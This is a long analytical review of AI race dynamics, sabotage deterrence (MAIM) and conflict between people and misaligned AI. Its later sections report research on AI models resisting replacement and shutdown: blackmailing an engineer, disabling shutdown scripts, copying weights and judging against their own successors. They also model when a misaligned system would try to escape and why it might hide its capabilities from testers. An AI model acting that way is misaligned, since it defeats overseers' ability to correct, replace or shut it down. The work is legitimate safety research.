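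For example, let I be 1, π be one half and D be 20. The suicide region then runs from V = 2 to V = 22. If V is 10, the state that deploys first can expect −6 and the other −10, so each would rather be first. If D rises to 100, the payoffs become −46 and −50. The advantage of going first is still 4, but the suicide region now extends to V = 102. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter either state, and it widens the range of V over which deployment is irrational for the two together.

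Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In the AGI model, waiting does not protect a state from a rival's misaligned system.

The result depends on each state expecting the other to deploy at once, with an equally unsafe system. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −6. In a 2025 model that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider the choice before the race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so a state has to take its rival's acceleration as given. That is an empirical claim about today's governments and companies, and it can't be tested with the model.

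Neither state in Tan's model starts with a lead, but a lead would matter because it allows time for safety research. In the model, the probability that AGI is aligned after τ (tau) years of this research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ (lambda) is the speed of learning. If one year of research gives a 50% chance of alignment, a leader that uses all of a seven-month lead for safety research and deploys just before its rival has a 33% chance. With a two-month lead, the chance is 11%.

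A shrinking lead can also press the leader to release its system hastily, while it can still be first, instead of attacking its rival. Hasty deployment is far easier than war because it requires no order to the armed forces and invites no immediate retaliation. Companies can do it without their government's involvement, and customers may welcome it. Companies already seem to face some pressure of this kind, as when Anthropic made its promise to pause development depend on having a significant lead.

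Early deployment and attack could also make each other more likely. A follower that expects the leader to deploy early has less time to find an alternative to attacking. It also has reason to fear the leader's system even if it trusts the leader's intentions, because a misaligned system would harm both countries.

#### The belief that a rival is more careless

The pressure to deploy first grows if a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then also reduces the expected loss from catastrophe, by D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". If D is 20 and a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 40%, the premium is 2. This is more than the deployment cost of 1, so the state would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value.

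In this version, the people most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Tan's industry examples include Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to its competitors, and Dario Amodei, who argued that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to influence safety standards. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

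#### Making it less attractive to be first

Tan proposes changing the payoffs, for example by making a state or company that deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to everyone, which is 2D in a two-player game. Nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, but Tan thinks the prospect of liability would still deter reckless deployment. This may be true of companies under a functioning legal system, but two great powers have no court above them to impose liability.

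The other remedy is to share the gains from winning, so that coming second is less disastrous. In the example with D at 20, the follower would need about 48% of the gains to close the suicide region, and with D at 100 it would need over 49%. The follower would therefore have to trust the winner to hand over nearly half of its gains once the winner could keep them.

### Whether a leader can promise restraint

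Patell and Guest study this problem of trust for the United States. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of adversaries, even if powerful AI would make it easy to "trample" them. Restraint is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. They argue that this would not be an undue concession, because a war with a near-equal would do the United States extreme harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes put stability ahead of the ability to win a war when it designed its nuclear forces.

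American companies, not the government, are building the most advanced AI, but adversaries may not make that distinction. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw its abilities as an extension of American state power.

#### Why promises are hard to believe

Patell and Guest identify two problems. In the power-shift problem, penalties that would restrain the United States today may have little effect on it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. In the type-shift problem, US intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because current ones want more once they can get it. A rival might believe the current American president and still doubt the next one, or the same one after gaining a decisive advantage.

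These problems weaken the usual ways states make promises credible. A government can stake its reputation on a public pledge, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish the United States only while they still have some power over it. A government can also spend money now to show that it is sincere, but an aggressive government would spend the same money, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. Maintaining an expensive commitment year after year fails for the same reason.

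A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word is more promising, because it gives even an aggressive government a reason to comply. But the deposit would have to be worth more than domination, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after an AI boom.

The strongest assurance would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or always refuse to use them. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and adversaries would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems, which might require tracking computing power throughout the country. Even a system that refused to attack anyone might help invent a technology that someone else could use for an attack, or help build a successor without the same limits. A permanent restriction would also be dangerous if its makers had chosen it badly.

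#### What the United States could do

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI systems to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and continue regular diplomacy, which would help with the type-shift problem by giving adversaries new evidence of American intentions.

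Congress could demand more control over the use of force. A 2014 bill would have required consultation on conflicts expected to last more than a week, but an attack using AI might be over much sooner. The president can keep some covert operations from most members of the congressional intelligence committees indefinitely, and Patell and Guest suggest tightening those rules. They warn that new rules for AI weapons could backfire by leading adversaries to think such weapons are coming.

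Their more speculative proposals would bind the country more tightly:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy them.
- It could build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.
- It could arrange for important American assets to lock or destroy themselves if the United States launched a first strike.

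Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits now. An aggressive government might also recapture its chips by force, although it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its adversary.

#### Reassuring an uncertain rival

Reassuring an adversary is easier if it is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to trample it. If it thinks the probabilities of these events are 30%, 50% and 40%, it perceives a 6% risk of being trampled. Measures that halved only the last probability would reduce the risk to 3%, which might be enough to make an attack not worthwhile. If the adversary expects to catch up eventually, the promise not to trample it also needs to last only until then. Patell and Guest do not think their measures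 would completely reassure an adversary that is certain of all three points.

American restraint would address a follower's fear of the leader, the danger Katzke and Futerman describe, but it would not remove a leader's temptation to attack before it loses a monopoly on AGI. For that, China, as the side whose power is rising, would have to convince the United States that it would not exploit its new strength after catching up. China's promise would face the same two problems, but it might be easier to believe, because a follower that expected only to match the leader would have less to gain from breaking its word than a country with a decisive advantage.

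## Whether an attack could preserve or restore an AI lead

Even a government that no promise could reassure would have to consider whether an attack would work. In the worked example from the formal models, an attack with less than a 57% chance of stopping the rival was worse than peace, even without counting the risk of disaster. Most of the debate about whether an attack on an AI project could succeed concerns MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025.

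### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore threaten to disable the project, through anything from covert cyber operations to physical attacks on infrastructure. Each government would know this and hesitate to race. Proponents of this strategy expect such threats anyway and want governments to make them more predictable.

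The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that under MAD states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival's project succeeds. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption, although by the usual definitions it is prevention.

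Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires both sides to remain able to gain by striking first, whereas the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already questioned whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argued that a state that halts its AI development loses about as much as one that is attacked, since either way it loses the programme. Suppose a government values a finished project at 10 and sees an 80% chance that sabotage will stop it. If sabotage is no worse than giving up, carrying on is worth 2 on average and giving up is worth 0. The threat deters only if sabotage would leave the government over 2.5 worse off than giving up, for example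 because of wasted investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These points support the more modest claim that sabotage would slow a race, though Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state facing such a response would race at all costs.

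### No clear threshold

An attacker has to decide when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, by the AI-risk research institute MIRI, treats a clearly communicated red line as part of deterrence. It concludes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stability.

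AI systems improve through many steps, and a government could make each step small. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes this as "salami-slicing", in which the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that no single increase would prompt China to intervene. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, with slower gains in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, where cause and effect are hard to trace. If so, no single moment would give one country a chance of total dominance.

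Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold, which they call an intelligence recursion, at which AI systems carry out AI research without any human direction. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that the recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

They also argue that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney similarly argues that Russian pilots stay cautious near NATO countries although nobody has published the exact conditions for shooting them down.

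These comparisons support MAIM less than they seem to. Both sides can see a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border, and the defender can wait until it happens. Under MAIM, the attacker has to act before the harm occurs, in response to a change that is a matter of degree and takes place on a company's servers. A vague threat might still make a rival cautious, but the government that issued it would have no clear point at which to carry it out. Striking too early risks a war over a project that might have come to nothing, while waiting too long may give the rival time to build a system that can block the attack, as Rehman and colleagues warned.

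### Seeing a rival's progress

Attackers also need to know which project to stop. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things governments can most easily count, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models.

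Observers may miss a real breakthrough, or they may mistake a national cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence. Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when such races are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a rival's large AI projects aim at a decisive advantage, and that spies flag 80% of those and 10% of the others. Only about 30% of the flagged projects would then be aiming at a decisive advantage, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time.

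The problem grows with the number of projects. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models, some of them at several sites. According to AI Frontiers, China has the easier task for now, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and open societies are easier to spy on. Each government also has reason to deceive the other about its progress. If each suspects that the other is about to attack on a false alarm, it may strike first, which would turn a preventive motive into a preemptive one.

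Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Even if so, that would not make an attack more likely to hit the right target. They propose verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, explains why this might work for the largest systems. Each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were and how their owners used them could limit unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone would distinguish civilian from military use. The inspections would therefore need the rival's consent, and a government that obtained it would have less need to attack.

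### Copies that survive the attack

A trained model is stored as files of weights, the numbers it learned during training, and a developer can keep copies in several places. Destroying a data centre would remove the machines running the model but might leave the model itself intact. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so any company with access to enough chips could go on using those models after an American attack on the developers' buildings. The attack also would not erase methods that engineers remember or have described in papers.

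Copying may also remove the follower's reason to attack. Delaney notes that a follower able to steal weights even during an intelligence explosion might never fall far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, which would make such theft feasible for a capable state. Better security would protect the leader's advantage but remove one of the follower's ways to keep up without force.

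Delaney says that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch projects and, if alarmed, disrupt them without missiles. But AI Frontiers observes that the spying that lets a rival monitor a project may also let it steal the secrets needed to get there first. A leader that tolerated such spying could lose part of the lead it was trying to protect.

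A stolen model, however, has only the capabilities the leader had on the day of the theft, and the thief needs computing power to run it widely and to develop its successor. Delaney thinks China's shortage of chips might keep it from competing even with the same models.

### Concentrated computing power

The best argument that an attack could work is that advanced AI depends on a small number of very large facilities. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these facilities contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also say the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

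The Institute for Progress roughly estimates that each halving of a country's computing power sets it back a little over three months, which gives an idea of an attack's possible effect.

| Share of a rival's AI computing power destroyed | Rough setback |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months |
| 75% | 6–7 months |
| 90% | 11 months |

These setbacks would appear only if the shortage lasted, so a country that rebuilt quickly would lose less. If the attacked country retaliated by destroying the same share of the attacker's computing power, the gap between them would not change, although both would advance more slowly.

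Destroying three-quarters of a great power's AI computing power would also be an enormous operation. Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The target could adapt by spreading training across many sites or building protected ones. Delaney counters that this would take a lot of time and money, which might let the attacker catch up anyway.

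RAND researchers have proposed making attacks pointless by preparing to withstand them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Karl Mueller's chapter for Perry World House and RAND explains the drawbacks of physical protection. The defender must fund protection in advance, may slow its own research, and has to cover many weak points while the attacker needs only one. Even good defences may fail to deter if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying, as with some cyberattacks.

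Protection could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A rival that saw a protected site being built would know that it would soon lose its chance to stop the project, so the construction period would be a window of opportunity to attack.

### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

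The war on Iran provided the first real test of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel renewed their attack, drones hit facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and cites the Uptime Institute's judgement that this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider.

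*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that the outages spread to banking and payments. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites that back one another up. The attack disabled two of the three sites in the Emirates at once, which defeated the standard recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Those plans are better suited to a fire or power failure at one site than to an enemy who can attack several.

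Amazon warned at the start that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran struck Bahrain again some weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that the company expected restoration to take several months. The buildings were still standing and both sites were partly running, but Amazon urged customers to move to other regions.

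Drones can therefore put a large data centre out of normal use for months without destroying it, and further attacks can prolong the repairs. Meanwhile, the owner can move work to other sites if it has spare capacity there. An AI developer with chips in several countries could do the same, although a training run that needed one very large site would be harder to move.

The episode is much weaker evidence about an attack meant to stop an AI lead. Iran hit general cloud facilities in two small, nearby states without nuclear weapons, during a war that had already begun. The facilities had some connection to military AI, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Interrupted banking services are also a poor guide to how long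 a developer would need to resume training a model.

### Nuclear retaliation

The United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked on their own territory. In a chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon writes that AGI would change this only if it made possible either a strike that disarmed the enemy or a near-perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable system could give leaders a reliable estimate of success. The target could also add decoys, isolate its communications from outside networks and choose its moves at random. A perfect defence would have to stop many missiles that change course unpredictably, as well as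 weapons not delivered by missile. Russia has developed new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, the follower has less to gain by attacking, because the leader's AGI would not leave it defenceless. He points to North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade even though North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race would be much less frightening if AGI gave no decisive strategic advantage, because the losers might catch up in time.

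Fearon also compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins however much the other cares about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side can raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. A government whose data centres had been attacked might care a great deal, but an attacker that believed its survival was at stake might accept just as much risk.

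Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Fearon's premise. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, mainly because it could invent and deploy new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Fearon answers that building factories, training personnel and organising militaries takes time, which gives the other side a chance to adapt. Mueller likewise assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. But he warns that a government might still attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

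Fearon's argument is strong against the idea of a sudden, safe victory over a nuclear power, but it applies less to small or deniable attacks. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while strikes on an adversary's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. The methods least likely to start a war are probably also the ones that a rival could recover from fastest.

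### Taiwan's chip factories

The American and Chinese governments could both see a closing window of opportunity in Taiwan. The United States can limit China's computing power while the best chips come from Taiwanese factories that sell to American companies and obey American export rules. That advantage would shrink as Chinese manufacturers improved. China can threaten American AI by threatening the same factories, but only while American companies depend on them, and new factories elsewhere would reduce that dependence.

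Either side could act on these fears without attacking a data centre. A blockade or war that stopped the chip factories would cut off new chips but not affect those already installed, so its effect on AI would grow over time. It would also hurt the attacker's own industry and many other countries.

Fearon thinks that if China obtained AI-assisted targeting first, the technology might help it disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He adds that mobile launchers, submarines and bombers can make American forces harder to destroy, but that the United States would need time to adapt. Until these measures were ready, American officials might fear an attack, and Chinese officials might see their best opportunity to launch one.

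A war over Taiwan could spread to the AI projects themselves. Mueller notes that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI sector to put pressure on its opponent or to weaken the opponent's forces and economy. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney identifies three premises in the forecast that MAIM will restrain an American race and gives a personal probability for each. The same reasoning would apply if the roles were reversed or Russia were the attacker.

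1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months: about 60%.
3. If both hold, the United States will back down to avoid a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying the three credences gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold. Delaney justifies the multiplication by calling the premises "largely independent", but this is unnecessary because each credence already assumes that the earlier premises hold.

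The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate correctly. Delaney acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so the attacks that happened would tend to be those in which China expected Washington to back down. Suppose the first premise has a 70% chance of holding and, if it holds, there is a 50% chance that the United States would back down if attacked. Suppose also that China guesses fairly well, attacking in 90% of the cases in which the United States would back down and 30% of those in which it would not. China then attacks 60% of the time, as in Delaney's estimate, but the United States backs down after 75% of the attacks. Using 50% for the third premise would put the combined chance at 21% instead of about 32%. If China guessed badly, the error could go the other way.

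Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months and the United States does not back down, which is the case most likely to end in a major war. Because the second premise counts only attacks that happen, the 25% excludes cases in which the threat alone prevents a race, which MAIM's proponents would regard as their greatest success.

Delaney treats whether MAIM would be good as a separate question. The answer depends on how likely the threats are to cause a nuclear war, how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much worse the future would be under one dominant country than under two. People who disagree about these could accept all of Delaney's credences and still reach opposite conclusions.

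### The delay compared with the lead

Delaney uses six months as a threshold in a definition, not as a forecast of what an attack would achieve. The closest evidence on conventional attacks suggests a delay of similar length. By American estimates, the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants caused a delay of about six months, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months. Hendrycks and Khoja's "months or years" refers to blocking chip supplies. Delaney thinks a nuclear attack could set AI development back by years, but would risk a general nuclear war.

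China has lagged behind the United States in AI by an average of about seven months since 2023. If a Chinese attack stopped American AI development for six months while China continued at full speed, China would still be a month behind. But China would probably slow down too, because some of its progress comes from copying American models. If its pace fell by half during those six months, it would end up four months behind. To catch up, a follower would need to stop the leader for longer than the length of the lead, and then keep it from recovering.

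The calculation looks better for a leader, at least at first. The country in the opening example is eight months ahead of a rival that will draw level in two years. If an attack stops the rival for six months, the lead grows to 14 months. If the rival then catches up at its old rate, it would draw level four years after the attack instead of two.

But that assumes the rival would catch up no faster from further behind. A rival that had fallen 14 months behind would have more of the leader's work to copy, and could narrow the gap quickly once it rebuilt its data centres. Any retaliation against the leader's facilities would further reduce the gain.

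Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the gap between them is small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. In that case a six-month delay could matter a great deal, but the attacker would have to recognise the moment and strike successfully just as the leader's systems were improving fastest.

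In an ordinary race, a conventional attack would probably delay the target by about the length of the existing lead, at the risk of war between nuclear powers. The delay would last only if the two governments used it to agree on limits. Delaney thinks China might accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage would hold off superintelligence for some years while states set up verification. Both views depend on the two countries reaching a bargain after an attack when they could not reach one before.

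## When one side of the contest is an AI system

A government that attacks a rival's AI project wants to stop the people who control it. If the project has produced a misaligned AI, the opponent may be the AI system, which may have its own reasons to act before its window of opportunity closes. A developer may face a similar choice when it thinks a competitor's system is becoming dangerous.

### People and a misaligned AI

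The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war to people and AGI. Goldstein considers systems that have roughly human-level abilities, have goals that conflict with people's, and can plan around an opponent's choices. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The argument therefore covers a middle period, which could be short if AI improved quickly.

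One objection is that AI systems have no government to wage a war. Goldstein replies that most wars today are civil wars, and that loosely coordinated systems could fight a guerrilla campaign without a state. Some AI agents have already coordinated without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how an evaluation would score them, so this was not a fight for survival.

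In Goldstein's account, people are the declining side because more data and computing power improve AI predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. This creates a commitment problem. The AI can foresee that people may act first, so it has a reason to strike before they do. Rendall and colleagues note that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

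Some bargains would shift power between people and the AI. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and one allowed to improve itself would become stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement would shift power somewhat. But if Fearon is right that gradual concessions need not cause war, small, reversible steps might work where a single large one would not.

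The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought such a war before, test scores do not show how likely each side is to win, and people may assume that AI systems will always be docile. Suppose people put their chance of winning at 95%, the AI system puts its own at 40%, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. People then expect fighting to get them 76% of the original stakes, and the AI system expects 32%. These add up to 108%, so no peaceful division could give both sides as much as they expect from war.

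Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. Human enemies rely on lines that both recognise, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians for humans to spare in return, and the data centres that run them may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

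Instead of starting a war, people could halt AI development at its current level. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models this choice. People halt if they expect the next bargain, with a stronger AI, to leave them worse off than the present one. Because of the commitment problem, they may halt even when both sides would gain from continuing.

To halt in time, people must know how capable the AI is. Mohseni shows that a capable AI has reason to hide its ability if revealing it would lead to a halt. The AI benefits from hiding when the burden of doing so is less than (1 − η)V, where η (eta) is the chance that testers notice and V is the value to the AI of continuing. If V is 10 and testers notice 60% of the time, the AI benefits whenever that burden is less than 4. The same holds for an aligned AI that values continuing, so concealment would not prove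 that a system was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on measured capability alone.

### When the AI system is the declining side

AI in general may be gaining power while a particular system is about to lose all of its own. Developers routinely correct models and replace them with successors. A misaligned system that expected this would have a window of opportunity that closed when it was replaced.

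Suppose such a system has a 5% chance of escaping control if it tries now, and that the chance will rise to 50% if it stays in service and gains more access to its developer's computers. Waiting is then better for the system as long as it has more than a 10% chance of staying in service. If it is certain to be replaced next week, trying now is better.

Frequent replacement could therefore provoke attempts, but they would come early, when they are likely to fail and alert the developer. The motive would disappear if the successor shared the system's goals, since the successor could pursue them just as well.

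### What models do when they face replacement

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional company emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by the software developer Willison, the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour in others. The researchers cautioned that they had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, while real situations usually offer other options (Fortune, 2025).

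Palisade Research also tested how models respond to a script that would shut them down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to comply, and in 7 of 100 when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again, as one would expect if a permanent shutdown is a stronger motive to resist than a temporary one.

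#### Judging their own replacements

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the test results of an existing system and a slightly better candidate. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model recommended against replacement in the first role but for it in the second.

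Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way more than 40% of the time. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reversals were most common when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, a gain small enough to dismiss as not worth the trouble of switching. They were rarer when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model.

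This is weaker evidence of a wish to survive than it seems, because a model may argue for whichever side it has been assigned. Sonnet 4.5's low score is also hard to interpret. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Those two models had the lowest scores in Migliarini and colleagues' experiment, so the training may have lowered their scores there without changing their behaviour more widely.

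Anthropic's experience supports this caution. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail on the test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of why the behaviour was right cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, and the benefits carried over to a wider range of situations.

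#### Results on 2026 models

The newest results concern orders to stop work, a milder threat than replacement. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such orders into recordings of software tasks and asked seven recent models to respond. The models could confirm that an order was genuine by checking its digital signature. In 63,000 tests, they failed to follow 0.8% of the orders on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third, Terminal-Bench 2.

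The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2. The last two columns come from tests without a signature check, and the final column shows how often a model obeyed a fake order hidden in a file or in database search results.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
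| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop orders carried no signature, the models that stopped most readily for their operators were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. A rival could use this to sabotage a project. The reasons models gave for carrying on were usually that the order might not be genuine or that the task was unfinished. This suggests they were trying to continue the work more than to avoid being switched off, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

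*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports more worrying behaviour. All the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect themselves or another model, for instance by disabling a shutdown process or copying a model's weights elsewhere. A review of the wider evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the support for self-preservation as weak but positive. It warns that the dramatic scenarios may have prompted the behaviour. The two studies it reviews did not test for subtler forms, such as hiding abilities, which are the kind Mohseni's model predicts.

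### Deals with AI systems

If a misaligned system has only a 5% chance of success, it should prefer any guaranteed benefit that it values more than 5% as much as success. People could therefore offer it a deal while it is weak and would accept less. They might offer computing time, money to spend on its goals, or a promise to store its weights and run it again later. That promise would address the finality of shutdown, which seemed to increase resistance in Palisade's tests.

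A system that had accepted retirement in return for a developer's promise could not punish the developer for breaking that promise. The system's own promise would be no easier to trust, since it could accept what it was offered and wait for a better chance to escape. The system would also have to admit that it was misaligned before it could negotiate, and it would hide its misalignment if it expected to be retrained for admitting it.

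Goldstein suggests giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose trade by fighting. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps, whose assets a court could confiscate if the AI broke an agreement. The main objection is that a misaligned AI could behave well until it had legally acquired enough resources that it no longer needed to. The paper replies that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, and that A-corps with profitable trade would have a reason to help catch rogue systems.

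Mohseni thinks trade can protect people only while the AI needs them or they can hurt it. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as before AI. If the AI could produce 95% of its output without them, their cooperation is worth 5% to it. If they could also destroy 3% of its output in a conflict, an AI that cared nothing for them would give up at most 8% to keep the peace, which is less than they need. But an AI that had no use for people's land or energy might leave them alone, and then they would lose nothing when trade ended.

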